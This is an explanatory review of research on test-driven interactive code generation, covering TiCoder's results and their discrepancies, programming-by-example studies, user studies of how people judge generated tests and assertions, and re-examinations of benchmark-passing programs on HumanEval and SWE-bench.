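In a 2022 experiment by Lahiri and colleagues with OpenAI's Codex, TiCoder proposed at least one correct test that the user could keep for 87% of MBPP problems, after an average of 1.7 questions. For HumanEval, it did so for 96% of problems, after an average of 1.5 questions.

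The gains in the table combine several effects. The column for no questions gives the success rate of a program picked at random, while the other TiCoder columns give the success rate of the top-ranked program. Some of the first jump may therefore come from TiCoder's ranking, which needs no user. The gains also do not separate misreadings from bugs, because the simulated user rejects both programs based on a misreading of the request and programs with a small mistake in a loop. A gain of 14 points therefore does not mean that 14% of the requests were ambiguous.

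### Checking the headline figures

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, and the body gives 45.73. Neither figure matches the printed results. Across the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate after five answers with outputs is on average 33.5 points higher than the rate without questions. The abstract also mentions four models, but the results cover seven. Without the three chat models, the average improvement is 43.9 points, which is closer but still doesn't match. The headline figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

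After five questions, the results with pass/fail answers and with supplied outputs differ by more than nine percentage points in 5 of the 14 cases, which contradicts a second claim, that the difference always stays within 9%. Four of these cases involve the two CodeGen models, with gaps of 11 to 19 points, and the fifth is code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, with a gap of 10. The claim holds for the chat models, where the gap is about 3 points or less. The gap is probably larger for weaker models because they more often propose tests with wrong outputs, and rejecting such a test usually removes fewer programs than correcting it.

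One result for CodeGen-6B on HumanEval should be impossible. The model solved 48.12% of the problems after five answers with outputs, but only 43.55% of the problems had a correct program among the 100 it generated. Removing programs cannot produce a correct one. The paper says that all experiments with a given model used the same stored programs, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

Every model improved on both benchmarks, so the main finding still holds. But 33.5 points describes the average gain better than 46, and about 19 points describes the gain for the GPT-4 models better.

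### Putting the tests in the prompt

A user who already has tests could include them in the request. The TiCoder experiment tested this by adding the benchmarks' own hidden tests to GPT-4-32k's prompt. On MBPP, the success rate of a single program rose from 67.13% to 78.26% with one test and to 80.88% with all of them. TiCoder reached 81.56% after one pass/fail answer from the simulated user. On HumanEval, the success rate was 65.25% with one test, 70.39% with all the tests, and 76.10% with TiCoder after one answer.

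Even when the prompt included the tests used for grading, the model's program failed some of them in 19% of attempts on MBPP and 30% on HumanEval. Running the tests is therefore safer than only including them in the prompt. However, the comparison favours TiCoder, which selected from 100 programs, while the prompted model generated only one.

A user who has all the tests could put them in the prompt, ask for five programs, and keep one that passes. At least one of the five was correct for 91.58% of MBPP problems, which is higher than both TiCoder's best result with this model and the 87.35% ceiling for 100 programs written without tests. Putting tests in the prompt changes what the model writes, so it can produce programs that were missing from the original sample. The weakness of the 91.58% figure is that the same tests were used in the prompt and for grading, so a program that works only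 on those tests would count as correct.

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) also found that tests in the prompt consistently raised success rates, even when the models were told not to use the tests.

A higher success rate doesn't prove that the model has adopted the rule behind the tests. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly in *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*. They wrote 20 kinds of vague request, each with two valid rules, and made six sets of inputs for each kind. One request was "Remove duplicates from a list", where rule A keeps first copies in their original order and rule B sorts the distinct values. For the input [3,1,3,2], the output was [3,1,2] under A and [1,2,3] under B. The model saw the same request and three inputs under both rules, and only the outputs differed. To pass, it had to write one program from A's outputs and another from B's, and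 each program had to follow its rule on 30 new inputs.

| Model | Followed both rules when tests expressed them | Followed A / B when words stated them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.6% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2% | 100% / 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.1% | 84.4% / 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 11.1% | 68.9% / 43.3% |

The two strongest models could write all the programs, but often did not infer from three examples which one the user wanted. Failures were more common when the examples contradicted the model's usual choice. Without examples, Qwen3.8-27B followed rule A 81% of the time and rule B 15% of the time. It followed A 96% of the time when given examples of A, and B 70% of the time when given examples of B. For the duplicates task, Qwen2.5-7B once responded to both sets of example outputs with `list(set(data))`, which guarantees neither order.

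These are small open models, and the experimenters turned off step-by-step reasoning in the three that support it, so the largest current models may do better. The estimates are also rough because there were only 20 kinds of request, and the 95% interval for Qwen3.8-27B runs from 48% to 83%.

Liang and colleagues also found that tests that catch more faulty programs are not necessarily more helpful to show a model. For 180 tasks, they compared sets of three tests that caught many faulty programs with sets that caught few. The better sets caught 30 percentage points more of the errors in a separate collection of faulty programs, but putting them in the prompt changed the models' success rates by only −0.6 to +1.1 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. A distinguishing input is useful mainly because the system runs the programs on it.

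### How often wrong programs fit the examples

A user's answers can help only if a wrong program still fits the examples given so far. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) works through a case where wrong programs keep fitting. A user wants the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text. The first example is a string of 29 letters with the answer "bd". Those are also the string's last two letters, so a program that always returns the last two letters fits the example too.

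| Example added | Program the system then proposed |
|---|---|
| 29 letters → "bd" | Take the last two letters |
| "cababc" → "ab" | Take the second and third letters |
| "bcaaab" → "aa" | Ignore the first pair and return the alphabetically first of the rest |
| "xyzzzy" → "zz" | The intended program |

Each wrong program fitted every example given up to that point. To exclude the third wrong program, the user had to read it, notice that it looked for the alphabetically first pair, and write a text whose most frequent pair came late in the alphabet.

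Peleg and colleagues also prove that examples sometimes cannot rule out what a programmer objects to. If a program contains a step that never affects the output, no example can rule out that step. Such a program behaves as the user intended, but a programmer may still reject it as slow or hard to read.

When a computer generates the examples, the method it uses affects how much ambiguity they leave about the intended program. In *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) compared four methods for a small language that manipulates lists of whole numbers from −255 to 256. In this language, a program that squares every number twice can accept only numbers from −4 to 4, because any others give results above 256. On lists of zeros and ones, it behaves like a program that changes nothing. So only a few of the possible inputs may be valid, and even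 fewer may help distinguish the program from others.

Two of the methods drew inputs at random, either from a range known to be safe or with a preference for small numbers. The third used a solver to find valid inputs that met simple conditions, such as "the output must differ from the input". The fourth also recorded how each line of the program affected the earlier examples, such as whether it changed the list's length or largest value, and required each new example to produce a different combination of these effects. Clymo and colleagues found that examples from their solver-based approach identified the intended program better, and that models trained on them performed better on examples from other sources.

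In any experiment where a hidden program supplies the outputs, the choice of inputs can make the task much easier or harder. Clymo and colleagues cite an earlier spreadsheet system that was 97% accurate on generated examples and 38% on real ones.

*Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) measured a similar problem in Python. Li and Ellis gave language models examples without a description of the task. Models with only general training did poorly, so they trained one of them further on artificial tasks of the same kind. The system sampled many programs, discarded those that contradicted the examples and returned one of the rest at random.

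On a set of difficult text-editing tasks, the largest trained model wrote at least one correct program for 88% of the tasks, but the system returned a correct one for only 82%. In the other 6% of tasks, the system had a correct program but returned a wrong one that also fitted the examples. A good question to the user could have fixed those cases. For the 12% of tasks without a correct program, no question about the existing candidates would have been enough. The 6% probably understates how often wrong programs fitted the examples, since a random choice sometimes picks a correct one.

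Flash Fill got 33% of these tasks right. The trained model was far less efficient, however, because it almost never wrote a correct program on the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of samples. It also depended on training with similar tasks. A smaller version scored 76% after training on tasks from the same collection, but 59% after training on simpler tasks from another. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can infer from examples alone.

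### Ambiguous requests and stronger models

TiCoder's gains were smaller for models that started out better. On MBPP, five answers with outputs from the simulated user added 52 points for CodeGen-6B and 19 for GPT-4-32k. A strong model makes fewer mistakes when the request is clear, but it can still write the wrong program when the request is ambiguous.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this with a version of MBPP that has stricter tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79.7% of the problems with the original descriptions and 44.0% when the descriptions were rewritten to be ambiguous. With 25 attempts at each ambiguous problem, it wrote at least one correct program for 52.1%. A system that only discards programs could therefore have gained at most about 8 points from those samples, even with a perfect user, because the other 48% of the problems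 had no correct program among the samples.

Models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous problem. In one original MBPP task, a function has to return the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. The researchers sampled ten programs for each ambiguous problem, and all ten behaved alike on 60% of the problems, though some of these shared readings were correct.

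Richter and Papadakis then simulated conversations with a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model writes ten programs for the request.
2. If they behave differently, the model asks a question in ordinary English about the difference.
3. A second language model, which knows the intended solution, answers it.
4. The answer goes into the request, and the model writes ten new programs.
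5. The conversation ends when all ten programs behave alike.

On the ambiguous MBPP problems, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% by the end of the conversation. When the model instead wrote 25 programs per problem without asking questions, at least one was correct for 48.4% of the problems. The final rate with questions was higher, so the answers led the model to programs it might not otherwise have written. But the success rate with the original descriptions was 75.8%, so the conversations recovered less than half of what was lost to ambiguity.

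On 23% of the problems, the ten programs agreed on a wrong answer at the start, so the model asked no questions. Other conversations converged on a wrong answer later. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an unusual input, the model asks about that input and the larger mistake remains. Sampling more programs helps, but Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 programs per problem to reduce the chance of missing another interpretation to 1%. Sampling that many with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all 378 problems in the benchmark would have cost more than $391.

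Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tries not to rely on chance disagreement between programs. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open, such as whether a position in a list counts from zero or one. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point. The system runs both and keeps an input only if their outputs differ. The user chooses between the two outputs, and the system stores the choice both as an instruction for later code and as a test.

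Mitsui built 40 tasks, each with one open point and two reference solutions that differ only on that point. Three models wrote 600 ordinary sets of tests, and 43% of the sets contained no test that separated the two references. When deliberately looking for a contrast, two models found a separating input for 37 of the 40 tasks. Choosing between the outputs on that input identified the intended decision in 34 tasks with one model and 36 with the other. When later requests included these stored choices, all 210 generated programs gave the chosen output on the stored input. On other inputs, the choices worked no better than a written rule that stated clearly when it applied.

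This is good evidence that naming the open point first helps a system find a useful question, but it comes from a small set of artificial tasks, and Mitsui did not compare the method with TiCoder. Going through the list of open points would also burden a person. When Mitsui asked a model to review the requests, the model found the planted point in all 30 reviews, but it typically listed seven points, and only 17% of the listed points concerned the planted one.

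Studies of questions in prose also report gains. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's success rate on MBPP from 70.96% to 80.80%. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) found improvements on three benchmarks that involve building larger software. In that study, having the model write a requirements document first helped, and asking the user questions helped further.

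None of these experiments repeats TiCoder's pass/fail procedure with one of the strongest models of 2026. A model as capable as Claude Sonnet 4.5 still clearly needed clarification. The gain from discarding programs is probably smaller than TiCoder reported, because a strong model produces fewer wrong programs to discard when the request is clear, and when the request is ambiguous, its programs are too often based on the same interpretation.

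### What a simulated user leaves out

TiCoder depends heavily on the simulated user's perfect accuracy, because one wrong verdict removes every correct program. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that five answers were all right would be 0.95^5, or 77%. For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, this would reduce the success rate with five supplied outputs from 86% to about 66%, slightly below the rate with no questions. Even with a 1% error rate, the success rate would be lower after five pass/fail answers (79.6%) than after one (80.7%). These estimates assume that every session uses all its questions and that the system never recovers from a mistake, although it sometimes could when no programs are left.

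A reference solution also gives an output for every input on which it runs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that access to a reference settles questions a user might find ambiguous. The user with the data file might have to look at it or ask a colleague before deciding whether 1 and `True` are the same value. A simulated user answers instantly, and the experiment treats the question as no more effort than any other. The simulated user cannot say that either output is fine, so an experiment may count a program as wrong for a difference that nobody would care about.

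When a language model plays the user, the system can ask questions in prose, but the model can introduce errors. Richter and Papadakis warn that real users may respond differently from their simulated users. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) limits this risk by storing the answers in advance. A language model checks three times whether each question matches one on a list of expected questions, and the majority result is used. If the question matches, the system receives the stored answer, but the list has no answer for a sensible question that nobody anticipated.

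In other respects, a person can do more than the simulated user can. They can reword the request, read the code, or add an example that none of the proposed tests covers, and any of these could lead to a program outside the original 100. TiCoder's upper bound therefore applies to people who only answer its questions.

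## Studies with people

Unlike simulated users, people sometimes misjudge a test because they misread a description, overlook a detail or approve an answer that only looks right. Researchers have to watch people at work to learn how often this happens and how much of TiCoder's benefit remains despite these mistakes.

### Three ways to choose among five programs

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* reports a user study with 15 participants, who each did three tasks in a video call of about 45 minutes. For each task, they read the description of a Python function and looked at several programs. They then had to say which program was correct, or that none was. The functions came from MBPP:

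- decide whether a text consists of two sequences of lower-case letters joined by one underscore
- find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0
- find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that form an increasing sequence

Each task had five programs. GPT-3.5 had written four faulty ones, and the fifth was MBPP's reference solution, repaired where necessary. Each participant used three assistants, one per task, and the experimenters varied the order and the pairing. The first assistant showed all five programs at once. The second began with two tests, which the participant approved or rejected. The third began with only the inputs of those tests, and the participant supplied the outputs. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that contradicted the participant's answers, which left three or four programs if the answers were correct.

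| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Participants reported significantly less load with both kinds of test. The differences in time and confidence were too small to rule out chance.

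Lahiri summarizes this as a study of "15 professional developers" with p < 0.001, but the paper's table lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, and its p-value is 0.001. Still, 11 of the 15 had used Python for more than five years.

With 15 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. If 6 of 15 succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from 20% to 64%, and if 12 succeed, from 55% to 93%. The published 84% is either an estimate from the statistical model or a share of a smaller group, because 12 of 15 people would be 80% and 13 would be 87%. The study supports the claim that approving tests helped on these tasks, but not that tests double a programmer's accuracy in general.

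The improvement could have several causes, which the study doesn't separate. Participants with tests had fewer programs to examine, which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. They could also reuse the tests when they ran the programs themselves. The tests also gave them a concrete way to talk about the task. One participant without tests struggled to ask what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until making up an example list.

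The experimenters also made sure the tests would be useful by running the generated tests on the five programs in advance and keeping ones that ruled out one or two programs. TiCoder cannot do this in normal use. The correct program was also always among the five, so no participant faced a set of programs that all did something other than what was requested.

In the product task, everyone who saw tests answered them correctly, but two of the participants who had supplied outputs still chose a faulty program. One participant got all three tasks right without help from the assistant by working through every program by hand, looking for the bug in each and then running tests to confirm it. This person took a relatively long time, but across all participants, time spent on a task had almost no correlation with success (r = 0.016).

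### How one wrong answer removes the right program

In the task about missing numbers, one test used the list [1,2,4,6], for which the right output is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3.

The gap between 2 and 4 in the list is easier to notice than the missing 0, so 3 comes to mind more easily than 0 when people have to fill in an empty field. When 0 is proposed as an answer, they only have to check it against the description's instruction to start from 0. This probably explains why the participants found it easier to recognize the answer than to produce it.

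The evidence for this difference is weak because each assistant had only about five users per task. Suppose five people saw the answer and made no mistakes, while four had to supply it and two got it wrong. Even if both forms of the question were equally hard, both mistakes would fall in the second group by chance one time in six.

The people who wrote 3 ruled out the correct program, and every remaining program returned 3 for this list. Running one of those programs on the list would therefore have seemed to confirm their wrong answer. They could still get the task right by saying that none of the remaining programs was correct.

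Approving a test that proposed 3 would have had the same effect, and *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* acknowledges that participants might not have caught such a test. In the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who could approve or reject them rejected them. One of these tests gave `True` as the output for "Hello_world". The description asks for lower-case letters, so the capital at the start was easy to notice, but one of the five people who had to supply the output still wrote `True`.

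A system can limit the damage from a wrong answer by giving the programs that contradict it less weight instead of deleting them. If users answer wrongly with probability e, the system multiplies the weight of each program that contradicts an answer by e/(1 − e), which is 1/9 when e is 10%. Suppose the correct program and a faulty one start with equal weight. After a wrong answer that favors the faulty program, the correct one is one-ninth as likely. One right answer to a question that separates the two makes them equal again, and a second makes the correct program nine times as likely.

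This works for random slips but not for a persistent misunderstanding. Someone who looks only for gaps inside the list will write 4 for [2,3,5], where the right answer is again 0. A list such as [0,1,3] gives 2 under either reading, so it can't expose the misunderstanding. More questions would then add evidence for the wrong program, because the mistakes are consistent with each other.

### Whether people notice a wrong check

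A language model can propose a test with a wrong expected output, and the user has to reject that test. The closest large experiment uses postconditions instead of single outputs. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers each judged ten postcondition assertions written by a language model. They saw each assertion with the function's description and code, and were asked to assume that the code was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately.

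The experiment used 26 functions from HumanEval, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the sorted, unique elements shared by two lists. The incorrect assertion builds the expected result by keeping each value in the first list that also occurs in the second. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right output is [1], but the assertion requires [1,1] because 1 occurs twice in the first list. 10% of participants noticed that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

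People did not accept every assertion. For a function called `match_parens`, 82% spotted the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognized the correct one. In a system like TiCoder, rejecting a correct assertion is as harmful as approving a wrong one, since either answer can remove the correct program.

These rates would make approval a weak filter. Suppose 75% of a tool's proposed assertions are correct. If a user accepts 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones, 81% of the approved assertions would be correct, and the user would have rejected about a quarter of the correct ones.

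Judging a single output is probably easier than judging a rule for all outputs, so the figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary tests. The experimenters also chose assertions with real logical errors and excluded trivial ones, and half the assertions participants saw were wrong. But participants had working code in front of them, which a TiCoder user doesn't have. The experiment's registered hypotheses concerned explanations in English, and the researchers noticed the difference between correct and incorrect assertions during the analysis.

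The explanations did not help on average. Accuracy was 54% when an explanation left out one of an assertion's conditions, compared with 63% with no explanation, though this comparison is only descriptive. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete explanations than with exact ones. Participants were nevertheless more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none.

Kaufman and Murali also describe sessions in which ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When the programmers considered an assertion wrong, they usually worked through a specific example in which it failed. But 14 of the 18 times they did this, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it. Of the 12 judgements that involved intuition, 7 were wrong.

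This suggests that input-output examples have an advantage, though the experiment did not test it. A programmer reading the faulty assertion about shared elements might never think of a list with two 1s. If a tool shows that the assertion requires [1,1] for the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the programmer only has to decide whether that output is right.

In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 participants handed in 1,780 tests written with a language model's help, an average of 59 each. In an earlier experiment, 48 people working without a model had averaged 27, so the tests written with help left about twice as many expected outputs for someone to check. The researchers ran the new tests on a version of the program without the planted bugs and inspected 158 failures by hand. They classed almost all of these tests as false alarms, for instance because an expected result contradicted the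 program's documentation. The participants had either missed these errors or not looked for them.

### Browsing programs or answering questions

Users can also resolve an ambiguity by looking at the programs themselves. *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015) compared this with answering questions. Mayer, Soares and colleagues' tool, FlashProg, extracts data from documents. The user highlights a few pieces of text, and the tool highlights others that seem to belong to the same category.

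The tool had three versions:

- The basic version showed only the highlighted text and the extracted table.
- A second version added the extraction program, paraphrased in English. The user could click on a part of it and replace it with one of up to five alternatives.
- A third version added questions about places where likely programs disagreed. When extracting authors from a bibliography, for example, it might ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither.

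The 29 participants ranged from one person with no programming experience to people with more than 15 years. Each used all three versions, each on a different file: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. The researchers chose 31 values in advance that were easy to get wrong and counted how many each participant extracted incorrectly. They did this instead of counting every error because overlooking one large record in the biology log would have produced over 140 errors.

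Participants made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01). They also made fewer when they could browse the program, but this difference missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06), although Mayer and colleagues call it significant. Errors did not differ significantly between the two additions, and neither addition changed completion times significantly.

Participants preferred the questions, rating them 5.4 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 4.2 for browsing. When the questions were available, 27 of the 29 participants used them. Only 13 opened the program viewer when they had it, and most of those 13 did not report trying the alternatives. One experienced programmer found the program understandable but couldn't tell how to change it.

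More than half of the people using the browsing version ignored the feature, so it is hard to explain why that version would reduce errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the extra display made people look at the tool for longer and catch more mistakes. Completion times were similar, however, which gives this explanation little support. The reduction in errors also had a p-value of 0.06, so it may not have been real.

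The questions were about the user's own document, where people could see the surrounding text. This probably makes the questions easier to answer than ones about a list that a language model has invented. The tool compared its first choice with only a limited number of alternatives, so the options it offered could all be wrong. The user then had to add an example by hand.

More than 50 people started the experiment but quit before the end. The error counts include the tasks these people finished, but the ratings come only from the 29 people who completed everything, and they may have liked the tool more than those who quit.

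### When people write the examples themselves

TiCoder and FlashProg pick the disputed inputs for the user, but in classical programming by example, people have to think of useful inputs themselves. *Towards Understanding Human Mistakes of Programming by Example* (Lee, Dugan and Bederson, 2017) studied mistakes in this kind of programming with an online experiment. *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the first study to test whether people's examples are good enough for a system to learn the intended program.

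In one study, 39 people were asked to teach a computer six operations on lists, such as finding the last element, the length or the largest element. Of these, 25 had a background in computer science and 14 did not. The participants read a description of each operation and could enter up to ten examples, but received no feedback.

People can easily give a poor example without noticing. The pair [1,2,3] → 3 is correct whether the program should return the last element, the length or the largest element, so it doesn't distinguish the three operations. A list like [7,9,2,5,1] does distinguish them, because its last element is 1, its length is 5 and its largest element is 9.

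The researchers gave each participant's examples to five learning systems, including a small language model for code, and tested the resulting programs on 2,000 new examples. They kept the score of whichever system did best. With examples from an expert who knew how the systems worked, at least one system learned each operation perfectly. For most operations, no system learned an accurate program from the participants' examples, whether or not the participants had a background in computer science. Even randomly generated examples worked better than the participants' examples.

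Pragmatic methods of ranking programs assume that people choose informative examples, and this result weakens that assumption. It does not show that people are incapable of choosing them, because the instructions asked for as few examples as participants thought necessary, and without feedback participants could not tell when they had given too few. A spreadsheet user who sees a wrong result in the next row can add another example. The learning systems also received no description of the task, whereas a modern code generator usually gets one.

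Other designs let the user say more with each example. In *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues (2020) built an interface for writing regular expressions, patterns that match text. A user who wants to accept phone numbers with an optional plus sign can enter one such number, mark the plus sign as literal and mark the digits after it as standing for any digits. These marks rule out expressions that a plain example would allow, such as one that accepts only that number. The user can also mark parts of a proposed expression as wanted or unwanted, and the interface shows similar examples and unusual cases to check.

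Examples are also easier to give when the programmer can see what the program is doing. In *Small-Step Live Programming by Example* (2021), 13 programmers used SnipPy, a tool that displays a program's values as it runs. They could change a displayed value to the one they wanted, and the tool looked for code that would produce it. This helped them solve harder problems faster, but their ideas of what the tool could do did not match its abilities, a mismatch the researchers call the "user-synthesizer gap". Someone who doesn't know the tool's limits can't tell whether a failure calls for a better example or a different approach.

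### Confidence and correctness

The experiments give little reason to expect that a system could use people's confidence to decide which answers to ignore or ask about again. In the TiCoder study, participants who approved tests scored 84% and those who supplied outputs scored 64%, yet the two groups were equally confident. With so few participants, that difference in scores is itself uncertain. Kaufman and Murali's larger experiment gives clearer evidence. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether the participant had judged it rightly or wrongly.

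Response times are only slightly more useful. Participants took 123 seconds on average to identify an incorrect assertion, 97 seconds to accept one by mistake, and 103 seconds to accept a correct one. A tool that asked people to take a second look after a quick approval would therefore interrupt right approvals almost as often as wrong ones.

FlashProg's users seemed to judge their own work somewhat better. Those who made more errors tended to be less sure of their results, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.07). Users were also somewhat more confident after answering the tool's questions (p = 0.07). Mayer and colleagues asked whether they would trust the program on other files, and answering the tool's questions made no significant difference. This caution was sensible, because those questions had covered only disagreements in the current file.

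People's opinion of a tool can also differ from how well they work with it. In 2018, Ruzica Piskac and co-authors had 27 IT professionals do the same three tasks with both StriSynth, a tool that writes scripts from examples, and PowerShell, an ordinary scripting language. The participants were faster with StriSynth but rated PowerShell as more helpful. A participant's preference for a test-based assistant is therefore weak evidence that it made their work more accurate.

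### Tasks that someone else has defined

In all the experiments that scored people's answers, the researchers decided what the program should do, because they needed a known right answer to count mistakes. The TiCoder experimenters wanted participants to resemble users who clearly understand what they want, so the experimenters answered their questions about each task but avoided giving examples.

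Some mistakes are hard to interpret because participants worked from a description that someone else had written. The people who wrote 3 for [1,2,4,6] may have understood the task and slipped, or they may have overlooked the words "starting from 0". A person who wanted the first gap inside a list, perhaps to find a missing ticket in a numbered series, would be right to answer 3. People working on their own problems might make fewer mistakes of this kind because they don't have to work out another person's meaning.

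The participants might do worse on other questions. They always had a description that determined the right answer, whereas users with their own data may not have decided yet what they want. None of these studies shows whether a proposed test helps people decide, or whether they simply approve the answer they are shown.

Small samples also can't rule out an error rate that would matter in longer sessions. Fifteen people judging two tests each give 30 verdicts. Even if all 30 had been right, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 9.5%. Just over half that rate would cancel TiCoder's simulated gain with GPT-4-32k on MBPP over five questions.

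The tests were probably easier to judge than those in everyday programming because the tasks were short. A participant could work out the answer for [1,2,4,6] by eye, but a test of a payroll system might require someone to calculate the tax on a month's wages. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* acknowledges that checking tests may not scale to more complex programs.

Short sessions also provide little evidence about habits. A participant in the TiCoder study saw four tests, while a programmer who uses such a tool every day might see hundreds in a month and start approving them without reading them. Kaufman and Murali limited each session to ten assertions because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that.

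## Programs that passed their tests, examined again

Most of the experiments with simulated users counted a program as correct if it passed the benchmark's own tests. Other researchers have taken programs that passed such tests and judged them by a stricter or different standard. The share that fails the second check shows how reliable the first result is.

### Adding tests to HumanEval

HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, and half of its problems have seven or fewer. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average to 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. For each problem, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs meant to be difficult. EvalPlus then made many more by changing these slightly, for instance by repeating an item in a list or adding 1 to a number. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs.

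GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests, 20 (14%) failed at least one new test.

One of ChatGPT's faulty programs was supposed to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists share, the same task that misled most of Kaufman and Murali's participants. The program sorts the shared elements but then converts them to a set, a Python collection with no guaranteed order, before returning them. On HumanEval's inputs, the numbers happened to come out in ascending order. But if both lists are [6,8,1], the program returns [8,1,6] in standard Python, which arranges a small set of integers by their remainders after division by 8 (here 0, 1 and 6).

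Most of the 764 tests proved unnecessary. Liu and colleagues also added much smaller sets of the new tests, chosen by different rules, to HumanEval's own.

| Tests | Average number per problem | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval's own | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| With tests chosen to run every branch of the code that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| With tests chosen to catch small bugs planted in the reference solution | 11.4 | 82.9% |
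| With tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| With tests chosen by all three rules | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| All the new tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per problem, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, lowered GPT-4's score by 9.7 points. The other 750 tests per problem lowered it by only 2.5 more. This supports choosing inputs that distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, since tests that merely ran more of the code exposed far fewer errors.

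The new tests depend on correct reference solutions, and Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected 12-31-1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. A simulated user who relied on that solution would reject a correct test that expected the date to be valid. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the solutions before using them. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also specified which inputs are valid, so that no program would fail on an input it was never meant to handle.

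The extra tests also changed how models compared. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests at 73.2%. With the extra tests, it scored 64.6% and ChatGPT scored 63.4%. The gap is only two problems, but it shows that weak tests can inflate some models' scores more than others'.

### Fixes for real bug reports

Unlike HumanEval's short exercises, SWE-bench's 2,294 problems are real ones from 12 open-source Python projects. A tool receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. SWE-bench then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers look for vague reports and unfair tests, and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that passed this review.

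SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, so a patch can break something else and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass with the developers' patch and fail with the tool's, or the other way round. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

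| Tool | Patches that passed SWE-bench Verified | Failed the project's other tests | Behaved differently from the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |

A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They compared each patch with the original report, the project's code and the developers' solution. They judged 22 patches wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51 because the reports did not specify the intended behaviour.

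One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that creating a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was turned off produced an error about imaginary coordinates. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the mistaken error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The developers had corrected the check instead.

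One of the undecided cases was a patch for Matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure to a file caused an error because Python could not save the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on. CodeStory's patch dropped the canvas, so a reloaded figure had none. With the developers' solution, the canvas was still available after reloading. Both patches removed the error, which was the only change requested in the bug report.

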